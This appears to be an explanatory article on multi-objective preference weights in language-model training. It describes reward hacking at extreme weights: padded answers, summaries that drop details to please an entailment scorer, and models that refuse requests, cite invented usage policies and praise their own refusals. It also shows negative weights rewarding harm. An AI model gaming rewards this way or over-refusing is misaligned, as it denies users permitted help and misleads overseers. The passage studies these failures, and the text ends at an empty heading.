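# Degenerate outputs at extreme and out-of-range preference weights in language models

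## What are preference weights, and when is a setting extreme or out of range?

Developers usually want a language model to meet several conflicting objectives at once. The standard example is an assistant that should be both helpful, meaning that it answers what the user asked, and harmless, meaning that it gives out nothing dangerous or abusive. These objectives conflict when a user asks about mixing household chemicals. A preference weight is a number that represents how much one objective counts in such a conflict, and some models let the user set it when asking a question. For instance, Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a model that reads an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the question.

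Models sometimes write degenerate output when a preference weight is set at or past the ends of its range. Degenerate output is text that any reader would find broken or useless, such as one phrase repeated until the length limit. A weight multiplies a score from a reward model, and the reason this happens at the ends depends on that score.

### Scores, penalties and weighted sums

A reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y), for one objective. It usually learns from pairs. People mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and training lowers a loss that Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, write as

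−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the other one, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scale has no natural zero, and a score of −8 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. Other reward models learn to reproduce ratings directly. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, verbosity and three other attributes. The scores from both kinds of reward model are proxies for what people want.

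Training then changes the language model so that its responses score higher, but with a brake. The model maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, normally the same model before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are), and β sets its strength. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for it: a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. A review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), adds that the penalty keeps responses varied, and states the solution in closed form. The best model gives each response a probability proportional to

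π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 7 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

With two objectives there are two scores, r₁ for helpfulness and r₂ for harmlessness, and the usual way to combine them is linear scalarization, a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂.

R then replaces r in the training objective. For example, a blunt reply might score 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, while a careful one scores 0.5 and 1. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the blunt reply has the higher total, 1.4 to 0.6. With the weights swapped, the careful reply has the higher total, 0.9 to −0.4. This assumes that both scores have a similar spread, since otherwise the more variable one dominates the sum almost regardless of the weights. Yang and colleagues rescale every reward to mean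 0 and standard deviation 1 before using it.

The simplex is the set of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. For two objectives it is the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and for three it is a triangle. At each corner, or end point of the segment, one objective has weight 1 and every other has weight 0. A setting is extreme if it is at or near a corner.

Lee and colleagues point out that when all weights are positive, a model that maximises the weighted sum cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. This guarantee does not hold at the corner (1, 0), where harmlessness has dropped out of the sum and the trained model may miss gains in harmlessness that would not have reduced helpfulness. Only the KL penalty still keeps the model's behaviour close to the reference model's, which is one reason corners are prone to reward hacking (raising the proxy score without achieving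 what the score was meant to measure).

### Four places where a weight can act

*Merge and Guide* (2025) sorts methods for controllable generation by stage, from prompt handling to text decoding. To understand failures at extreme settings, it helps to specify more precisely what the preference weight changes.

A preference weight can be text in the prompt that the model has learned to act on, such as "80% harmless". It can also set the proportions in which developers average the parameters (the learned numbers inside a network) of several specialists, which are models trained on one objective each. Rewarded Soups does this, and for two specialists the average is θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂. Weights can also combine the token probabilities of specialists running side by side. With two specialists, the next token is the one with the highest product π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂, a rule that Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024)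 derive in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. Finally, the weight can be the strength α with which a program adds a fixed vector v to the activations, the intermediate values a network computes as it processes text. *First-Order Steering* (2026) writes this as h′ = h + αv.

The number in the formula need not be the preference weight. The strength α does not belong to a simplex, and an "extreme" α is just a large one. Merging coefficients, which multiply the parameters of the models being merged, can also differ from the weights the user chose. Lee and colleagues describe Bone Soups, a method that trains its models on skewed mixtures of the rewards and then converts the user's weights into coefficients. None of the four mechanisms limits the values it accepts. A prompt can include "150% helpful", and each formula returns a result for negative numbers as well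 as positive ones.

### Three meanings of "out of range"

A preference weight can be valid and still lie outside the convex hull of the trained weights, which is the set of all their averages with non-negative multipliers that sum to 1. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a toy task in which a simulated fisherman either fishes or gathers wood, with the weight on wood set at nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. The hull of those settings runs from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1). The setting (0.95, 0.05) is valid but lies outside the hull, because no average of numbers up to 0.9 can equal 0.95. The corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), also lie outside. Using a setting outside the hull is extrapolation, and using an untrained setting inside it is interpolation.

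With more objectives, training weights that look reasonably spread out can leave most of the simplex uncovered. Suppose a developer trains on (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The convex hull of these weights is a triangle in the middle that covers 16% of the simplex.

**A weight outside the simplex.** Take (1.5, −0.5). The two numbers sum to 1, but one is negative, and the reward becomes

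R = 1.5r₁ − 0.5r₂.

Suppose two replies both score 2 on helpfulness, but the first scores 1 on harmlessness and the second scores −1. With weights of 1.5 for helpfulness and −0.5 for harmlessness, the first earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the second earns 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, whereas at (1, 0) they tie. Training at (1.5, −0.5) therefore favours the more harmful reply although it is no more helpful. It even favours a reply that is one point less helpful if that reply is more than three points more harmful. A user who enters 1.5 probably wants replies to be as helpful as possible, but the formula also rewards harm.

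Shi and colleagues deliberately allow such settings, provided that the weights sum to 1, and present them as a way to optimise for the opposite of a reward. In their safety experiment, the reward-model score for harmlessness fell from −8.26 at (1, 0) to −11.96 at (2, −1) and −14.88 at (5, −4). The helpfulness score rose only from 7.28 to 7.49 between (1, 0) and (5, −4), with a peak of 8.68 at (4, −3).

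A negative weight can be sensible. Wang and colleagues pair helpfulness with verbosity, which most readers do not want more of, and the setting (0.8, −0.6) asks for helpful answers that are short. (They scale their weights so that the squares, rather than the weights, sum to 1.) They drew their training settings from the arc between (1, 0) and about (0.71, −0.71), so (0.8, −0.6) lies outside the simplex but well inside the model's training range. A positive weight on verbosity would fall outside that range. The simplex is a convention, so whether a setting lies inside it does not show whether a particular model's training covered that setting.

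A setting can also leave the simplex because its numbers sum to something other than 1. At (2, 0), the training objective is 2r₁ minus the KL penalty. Dividing by 2 gives r₁ minus half the penalty, so the best model at (2, 0) is the best model at (1, 0) with β cut in half. The balance between the objectives does not change, but the model can drift further from the reference.

Some models take target scores instead of weights, and a target is out of range if it is higher than any score in the training data. In Rewards-in-Context, Yang and colleagues score every response in the training data, add those scores to its prompt, and train the model to produce that response. After training, the user's target scores go in the same place in the prompt. If the scores were HelpSteer's ratings, which stop at 4, a helpfulness target of 6 would be out of range.

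Under the conversion rule that Yang and colleagues chose for their experiments, a user who sets only weights cannot request a score above the highest in the data. Only a target entered by hand can exceed it. With N objectives, the rule sets the target to the highest score in the data, r_max, for any objective with a weight of at least 1/N. For a smaller weight w, the target is N·w·(r_max − r_min) + r_min, where r_min is the lowest score in the data. If both rewards run from −2 to 3, weights of (0.7, 0.3) become targets of 3 and 1, and weights of (1, 0) become targets of 3 and −2.

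Even then, two targets can be impossible to meet together when each is ordinary on its own. Wang and colleagues make this objection to SteerLM, an earlier model of the same kind. Their example is a request to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with very high helpfulness and very low verbosity, a combination that perhaps no response can satisfy.

### Does training on the corners settle the matter?

He and colleagues trained their language models on eleven weight settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. They argue that extrapolation is then "mathematically inapplicable" to valid weights, because any point of the simplex is a weighted average of the corners. For example, (0.37, 0.63) is 0.37 times (1, 0) plus 0.63 times (0, 1). If the training set includes the corners, its convex hull is the entire simplex, so every valid weight is a case of interpolation. They also tested interpolation on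 four groups of randomly drawn weights, for two pairs of objectives, and the model's scores came out in exactly the order expected from the weights.

This argument is geometrically correct, and it rules out one meaning of "out of range". But it covers only valid weights, and a user can still type a value outside the simplex, such as −0.5, into the prompt.

The larger gap is that the hull describes only which inputs training covered, and a model can still produce poor text on a covered input, even at a corner. He et al. include an example among their sample replies, from a trained corner with all the weight on helpfulness. Asked which superpower it would not want, the model listed some common superpowers, wished the user a fun day and said goodbye. The reply is fluent but doesn't answer the question. One sample proves little about how often this happens.

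The training distribution can also include extreme weights but rarely produce them. Lee and colleagues compared several distributions for drawing weights during training. One of them, a Dirichlet distribution with both parameters at 5, can produce any weight between 0 and 1, but a calculation shows that only about one draw in 560 has a weight above 0.9 on either objective. This was adequate for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness, but for humour against helpfulness the range of trade-offs the model could reach collapsed. A distribution that favoured weights near 0 and 1 restored it.

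### Degenerate and one-sided replies

A reply that neglects an objective with zero weight is doing what the setting asks for, and one should not count it as a failure of the control. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, with all the weight on harmlessness. Here are two invented replies:

> Some combinations give off toxic gas, so I would rather not go into detail. Please follow the labels, or call a poison centre.

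> Please stay safe. Being safe is safe. Please stay safe and please be safe and please stay safe and please

The first is one-sided. It withholds the list the user wanted, which would irritate many readers, but someone who had asked for maximum caution could accept it. The second is degenerate because nobody would want it under any choice of weights. A harmlessness reward model might still score the two alike, since neither contains anything dangerous, so a high score at a corner is weak evidence that the text is usable.

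Whether an output is degenerate depends on the prompt as well as on the wording. If the prompt had asked for the capital of France, the first reply would be useless to every reader, however well formed its sentences are. A fluent, detailed answer that helps someone commit arson, the sort of output a negative weight on harmlessness specifies, is not degenerate, though it may be far worse than repeated phrases.

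## Why does giving one objective all the weight encourage reward hacking?

The closed-form solution of KL-penalised training also covers several objectives, with their weighted sum in place of the single reward. For a given prompt, the best model gives each response y a probability p(y), where

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(y) / β ).

p_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for y, β is again the strength of the KL penalty, and rᵢ(y) and wᵢ are the score and the weight on objective i. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing the right-hand side by its total over all responses makes the probabilities sum to 1. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the formula shows which responses it favours.

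For any two responses a and b, the total cancels:

p(a)/p(b) = p_ref(a)/p_ref(b) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b)) / β ).

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, uses the one-reward version of this ratio to explain reward hacking. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability under the trained model depends only on their proxy scores. When the proxy scores the worse output higher, the trained model will produce it more often than the better one.

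### A padded answer

Suppose a model has two objectives, helpfulness with weight w and concision with weight 1 − w, and only two possible responses. An ordinary answer scores 0.8 on both objectives. A padded answer says everything twice and scores 1.0 on helpfulness and 0.2 on concision. The extra 0.2 on helpfulness is an error, because readers get nothing more from the padded answer and the reward model has only learned to associate length with help. The reference model is 100 times as likely to produce the ordinary answer as the padded one, and β is 0.02.

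At w = 0.8, the padded answer gains 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on helpfulness and loses 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 on concision. The net gain of 0.04, divided by β, is 2. The odds against the padded answer therefore fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, from 100:1 to about 13.5:1, and its share is 7%. The table repeats the calculation for weights closer to the corner.

| w | Helpfulness term | Concision term | Exponent | Padded answer's share |
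|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +8 | −6 | 2 | 7% |
| 0.9 | +9 | −3 | 6 | 80% |
| 1 | +10 | 0 | 10 | 99.5% |

As the weight on helpfulness goes from 0.9 to 1, the exponent rises by 4. Only 1 of those 4 comes from the extra weight, and the other 3 come from losing the concision term, which had penalized the padded answer. Putting all the weight on one objective is therefore dangerous mainly because it removes the others from the sum.

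Reward hacking also starts before one objective has all the weight. The padded answer becomes the more likely one at a weight of about 0.87, while concision still has some weight. The penalty for an exploit is the weight on the other objective multiplied by the points the exploit loses there, so when that weight is near zero, the penalty is small even if the loss is large. If the second reward model has the same fault as the first, the penalty is zero at every weight. For example, if the second objective were politeness and its reward model also scored long answers higher, balanced weights would give no protection against padding.

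The change is larger when there are more objectives. With five equally weighted objectives, each has a weight of 0.2. Giving one objective all the weight makes its weight five times larger and removes the influence of the other four, which might have limited reward hacking.

### Gains that a corner leaves unused

A corner has another defect, which does not depend on errors in the reward model. Lee and colleagues describe a guarantee that no objective can improve without another getting worse. This property is called Pareto optimality, and guaranteeing it requires every weight to be positive. At a corner, the best solution is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative improves every objective at once, but one may improve a single objective and leave the rest unchanged.

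*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), an engineering paper, states as a standard theorem that when every objective has positive weight, the solution with the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative improves one objective without worsening another. Suppose an alternative matched that solution on helpfulness and beat it on concision. With any positive weight on concision, the alternative would have the higher sum, so the solution could not have been the best. With zero weight on concision, the two sums are equal and the argument fails. For language models, *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) assumes that every weight lies strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes the case where one objective has all the weight.

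Suppose two answers both score 1.0 on helpfulness but 0.2 and 0.6 on concision, and are equally likely under the reference model. At w = 1, the trained model gives each half the time, for an average concision of 0.4. Always giving the more concise answer would raise the average to 0.6 with no loss of helpfulness, and would increase the KL penalty by only β times the logarithm of 2, or 0.014 points. The optimum at w = 1 does not include this gain because concision has zero weight there.

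A weight of 0.99 would cure this if there were no KL penalty, because the model would then always choose the shorter answer. With β at 0.02, the exponent in favour of the shorter answer is only 0.01 × 0.4 / 0.02 = 0.2, which raises its share from 50% to 55%. At w = 0.9 the share is 88%. So a tiny weight on the neglected objective satisfies the theorem's condition but changes the model's behaviour very little, unless β is very small or the difference in scores is very large.

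### Nine parts entailment, one part ROUGE

Some developers have avoided the corner deliberately. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, trained models to summarise news articles. One of their rewards came from an entailment model, which scores whether the article supports what the summary claims. Another was ROUGE, a formula that measures how similar a summary is to one supplied with the article. For an experiment that needed just one fixed reward, they did not use entailment alone. They used

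R = 0.9 · R_entailment + 0.1 · R_ROUGE,

and they explain that the ROUGE part is there to mitigate hacking of the entailment model.

Their description of the rewards suggests why this works. The entailment model favours concise summaries, while ROUGE favours longer, more descriptive ones. A summary that claims almost nothing, such as "A man spoke about his job", is easy for an article to support, but it has few words in common with a proper summary. Exploiting one reward therefore tends to lose points on the other.

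Even a weight of 0.1 on ROUGE mattered because the KL penalty was weak. Both rewards ran from roughly 0 to 1 after rescaling. At the weakest penalty, the training objective multiplied the reward by 0.99 and the KL divergence by 0.01, which amounts to a β of about 0.01. A summary that falls from the top of the ROUGE range to the bottom loses 0.1 points of reward, and at that β the loss divides its odds by about 20,000. However, if the same summary gains more than 0.11 on entailment, its total reward still rises.

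In their experiments with two and three rewards, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues did let entailment take all the weight. There they relied on the KL penalty, with the same multiplier of 0.01, which they judged "high enough to prevent reward hacking". The published comparisons do little to test that judgement when one reward has all the weight. The trade-off curves plot the rewards used in training, minus the penalty, so a hacked reward looks good on them. A separate evaluation, in which the language model Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared summaries, used only weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

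### How quality rises and then falls

A model trained on one reward is at a corner by definition, so earlier research on single-reward training applies directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label the better response in each pair, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

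They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, the ordinary kind of training against a reward. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the result had moved from the initial model by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

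R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. (They are α and β in the paper, but β already has another meaning here.) A large a means a fast initial gain, and a large b means the proxy's errors offset the gain sooner.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond the point where the gain is gone, the model is worse than it was before training, although the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they checked it at values up to 60,000.

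If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, only by less than expected. A fall in the gold score therefore requires noise with a different distribution, or errors that optimisation can exploit. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a reason to expect such errors far from the reference model, where the reward model has seen little training data. It warns that maximising the reward there can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses. A model with all the weight on one objective can reach that region with no second reward to counteract the first.

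Later work has confirmed the rise and fall, but it is less certain which equation describes it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from preference pairs without training a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), did about equally well.

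*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with current models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the proxies were fine-tuned Qwen3 models. Proxies that gave a score immediately reproduced the old pattern, in which the training score rose and the gold score fell. Proxies that reasoned before scoring led to models with very high gold scores, but those models had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy and then praise the refusal, which the gold judge scored highly. A rising gold score is therefore not proof of quality either, which weakens every experiment of this design, including the original one.

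Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed a question that Gao and colleagues had left without a clean answer, namely how the amount of preference data affects the curve. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

K is the KL divergence allowed between the model and the reference, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference cannot raise this ceiling and in practice risks over-optimization.

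They tested the prediction with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while M accounted for only 57.1%. Log M accounted for 99.0%, so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. In these tests, they selected among responses sampled in advance and did not train a language model against the proxy.

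This matters at corners because a model with several objectives usually has one β for all of them. Suppose its helpfulness reward is trained on 300,000 comparisons and its humour reward on 3,000. Aouad and colleagues' result implies that the humour reward supports a smaller KL budget, by about 4.6 units (the natural logarithm of 100) if the prompts overlap equally in both datasets. A β that works at the helpfulness corner can then be too low at the humour corner. None of the studies described here tests this inference directly.

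Collecting more comparisons during training is a common response to over-optimization, but this can make the problem worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a loop in which the reward model is repeatedly retrained on the language model's own outputs. If the language model exploits an error in the reward model, outputs that exploit it come to dominate the new data, and retraining can reinforce the error. The proofs assume a reward model with a unique best fit, which large networks do not have in general. In the paper's small-scale experiments, this collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

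### Would a strong KL penalty be enough?

A large enough β makes the padded answer rare. As β grows, the exponent in the formula shrinks towards zero and the trained model approaches the reference model, which rarely gives that answer. But the preference weights also lose their effect, because the same β divides every difference in score, whether the difference reflects an exploit or a trade-off the user wants.

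A second prompt, with two good answers, shows the drawback. A thorough answer scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.5 on concision, a short one scores 0.5 and 0.9, and the reference model assigns them equal probability. A useful control should give mostly thorough answers at w = 1 and mostly short ones at w = 0. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) measures how far a control moves an objective's score by the span, the difference between the objective's highest and lowest average score across the weights tested. The table gives the span in helpfulness for the second prompt, next to the padded answer's share on the first.

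| β | Padded answer at w = 1 | Thorough answer at w = 1 | Thorough answer at w = 0 | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 98% | 2% | 0.39 |
| 0.28 | 2% | 81% | 19% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 40% | 0.08 |

A moderate penalty works well here. Raising β from 0.02 to 0.1 removes most of the padding with almost no loss of control, but reducing padded answers from 7% to 2% takes away over a third of the span.

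The trade-off at β = 0.1 also depends on the exploit being small. If the reward model overrated the padded answer by 0.5 points instead of 0.2, that answer's share would be 60% at the same β. Holding it to 2% would require a β of 0.7, which would reduce the span to 0.11. In practice, a developer cannot set β this way because the size of the worst error is unknown until the model has found it.

The penalty also does not distinguish exploits from improvements. Suppose the padded answer were instead an excellent one that the reference model rarely writes, with the same scores and the same odds of 1 to 100. The formula would suppress it just as much. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the limitation similarly, saying that the penalty controls how far the model moves but not in which direction. In its summarisation experiments with a 1-billion-parameter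 model, a higher β kept the model closer to the reference but reduced exploration.

Other experiments also raise doubts about the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At any distance from the initial model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they caution that this may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs because they had not seen it improve performance.

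The penalty can also preserve faults that training would have removed. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which training had reduced hacking below its baseline, but raising β to 0.3 returned it to the baseline and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that, near the optimum, a model with a KL penalty has to give up some of its average return, which includes the penalty, to make bad outputs rarer. If the reference model sometimes writes harmful text, a strong penalty therefore helps preserve that behavior even when harmlessness has all the weight.

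Karouzos and Aletras also show that training with a KL penalty can still allow a wide range of control. On a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, their method had a span of 1.93 in helpfulness, against 0.30 for a model given the weights in its prompt. They compared ways of conditioning a model, not values of β, so their results do not show how much a stronger penalty would have reduced the span. They measured helpfulness with a learned reward model, so part of the span could come from reward hacking at its ends.

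Correcting the reward itself avoids the trade-off in principle. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give low estimates where it is uncertain, and reports that a language model could then maximise the reward without a KL penalty and without hacking it. The original reward model was vulnerable to hacking when optimised the same way. Pessimism lowers the padded answer's score and lets β stay small, but it works only where the reward model is uncertain about the answers it scores wrongly. Another option is to set a minimum score on the neglected objective, which restores a constraint that is lost when the other objective gets all the weight.

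## What do models write when one objective has all the weight?

Models tend to refuse requests when all the weight is on harmlessness. Models rewarded only for helpfulness often pad their answers, and those rewarded only for factual accuracy can write summaries that leave out most of the story. Each of these behaviors is an easy way to raise the only score that counts. Some of the replies are merely one-sided and others are degenerate, but researchers mostly publish average scores, which do not separate the two.

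### Refusals at full harmlessness

The wide span in helpfulness that Karouzos and Aletras reported came from a method they call LambdaMix. It adds two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, to a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. The preference weights set how much of each adapter goes into the network:

θ = θ₀ + c(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂).

θ₀ stands for the fixed parameters, Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the adapters, and c for a constant. At each training step, the method picks a pair of weights, mixes the adapters in those proportions and generates eight responses to each prompt. It scores every response on both objectives, rescales each score within the group of eight, and adds the two together using the same weights. The update then makes the responses with the higher totals more likely, subject to a KL penalty.

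Training starts at weights of (0.5, 0.5) and moves outwards. The schedule cycles through four target settings, two of which are the corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1). By the 50th of 500 updates, the settings aimed at a corner are within 0.3% of it. Nearly half of the training therefore happens almost exactly at a corner, so a lack of training there cannot explain a poor reply. At (1, 0) only the first adapter is active, but it is not quite a specialist because it also learned from mixtures in which the second objective counted.

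Karouzos and Aletras trained Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters and an Olmo model with 7 billion. They tested each model at eleven weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with one response per prompt. For the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, they published excerpts from the 9-billion-parameter model's responses to one question about popular manipulation techniques in marketing.

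| Weight on helpfulness | Response | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declines, and offers ethical marketing strategies instead | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | Explains scarcity messages, and warns against fake countdown timers | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | Explains how a high "original price" makes a discount look better, and mentions transparency | 8.0 | 7.8 |

All three excerpts are fluent and relevant. The refusal is one-sided, since the question is ordinary enough for a marketing course, but it is not degenerate.

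On this one prompt, the fully helpful response scored higher on harmlessness than the balanced one, 7.8 to 5.8, so moving all the weight to helpfulness improved both scores. On average over all 1,354 test prompts, however, the same model's harmlessness score never rose when the weight on harmlessness fell. Little in the excerpts explains the higher harmlessness score. The balanced response calls fake timers unethical, while the fully helpful one notes that the pricing trick works even with an inflated original price. The reward model may have scored one of them wrongly.

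Refusal can also be reward hacking, as it was for the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments that praised their own refusals. The LambdaMix reply contains no such praise. However, an average over prompts from a safety dataset does not show whether a model also refuses harmless requests, such as a request for a recipe.

Putting all the weight on harmlessness went less well in an older experiment. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a harmlessness reward alone. Its responses did not get longer, which is consistent with the reward model scoring shorter responses somewhat higher (a correlation of −0.3 among responses to the same prompt). But the outputs eventually "started to look strange", and they advise against optimising harmlessness on its own. They do not say how the outputs were strange, so the problem could be anything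 from odd phrasing to broken text.

### Padding under helpfulness rewards

Most of Singhal and colleagues' work concerned helpfulness. They trained the same kind of model on three datasets: WebGPT, which contains general questions with long answers, Stack, which contains technical questions, and RLCD, which contains conversations. Each run used a single reward and a KL penalty, which makes it a corner. They then replaced the learned reward with one that measured nothing except length:

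R = 1 − |length / L − 1|.

This reward is highest when a response has exactly the target length L, regardless of its content. The table gives average lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words) and how often simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred the trained model to the model it was trained from.

| Dataset | Length before | Length after | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
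|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. Its responses were shorter than the learned reward's on WebGPT (118 tokens), so a judge's preference for long text cannot fully explain the result. To measure how much of the learned reward's gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

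Their sample texts show what the extra tokens contained. Before training, the model answered a question about why adults do not roll out of bed with one sentence about muscle memory. After training, it gave seven sentences, the fourth of which begins with "Finally", and closed by discussing whether anything prevents people from getting up. Training improved the answer to a multiple-choice question about magnets, despite the padding. The original model wrongly picked paper cups and plastic cups, while the trained model correctly picked iron and aluminium nails, then spent a paragraph on the other options.

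The trained model's reply to one Stack question is harder to defend. The question was how to detect an unplugged power cord on Symbian, an old phone operating system, and the model replied with code for Android and a cheerful note in the style of a forum edit. However, the untrained model had replied with three links and no explanation. Since the untrained model can also write degenerate text, a bad reply when one objective has all the weight does not prove that the weighting caused it.

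Two details of the experiment probably hid the worst outputs. The evaluation stopped every response at 256 tokens, and the Stack model tended to write without end, so some of its samples break off mid-sentence. The evaluation also used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared and so suppresses the loops that many people would recognise as degenerate.

The KL penalty mattered even when the reward was based only on length. Without it, the RLCD model's responses grew from 98 tokens to 163, and its win rate fell from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, which the starting model would be unlikely to write. On Stack, though, removing the penalty had almost no effect.

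Putting all the weight on helpfulness does not always produce padding. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training. Simulated annotators preferred it to the model trained without balancing 57% of the time. The same correction failed on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy dropped to 53%, barely above chance. The output at full helpfulness weight therefore depends as much on the reward model and its data as on the objective.

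### Short summaries under factuality rewards

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues mixed ROUGE into their entailment reward as a precaution. A year earlier, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) had used entailment as the only reward, with a KL penalty, in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They trained T5 models of three sizes to summarise BBC articles in one sentence, and the reward was a classifier's log-probability that the article supported the summary.

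The result depended strongly on model size. With identical training settings, the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters shortened their summaries only slightly. Roit and colleagues write that the 220-million-parameter model "completely degenerates", and its summaries were half as long as the reference summaries. They offer two possible reasons. A larger model may be better able to satisfy the reward while still summarising properly. A larger reference model may also assign lower probability to an uninformative summary, which makes the KL penalty more effective against it. Size may not be decisive, since human raters found 96% of the summaries from another version of the small model comprehensible.

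At 11 billion parameters, giving one objective all the weight improved the summaries by most standards. With the weaker of two KL penalties, average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. The share of summaries that human raters judged to cover what mattered rose from 62% to 78%, and the share they judged fully supported by the article rose from 27% to 57%. The share the classifier labeled as supported rose from 64% to 95%, a gain about the same size as the raters found, but the classifier greatly overestimated how many summaries were supported.

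To see how the model earned its reward, Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer. For example, "landed in Florida," in a summary about two astronauts, became "returned to Earth" slightly later in training. In another summary, about arrests, the model dropped the suspicion of manslaughter and changed the dead child's age from three to four. Leaving out details reduces errors because there is less to get wrong. Too much omission leads to the small model's collapse, but a moderate amount produced summaries that readers preferred.

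The model did not resort to copying sentences from the article, although Roit and colleagues had also expected that it might, since an article always supports its own words. Their measure of copying, roughly the average length of a copied passage, rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 tokens.

### Copied text when relevance has no weight

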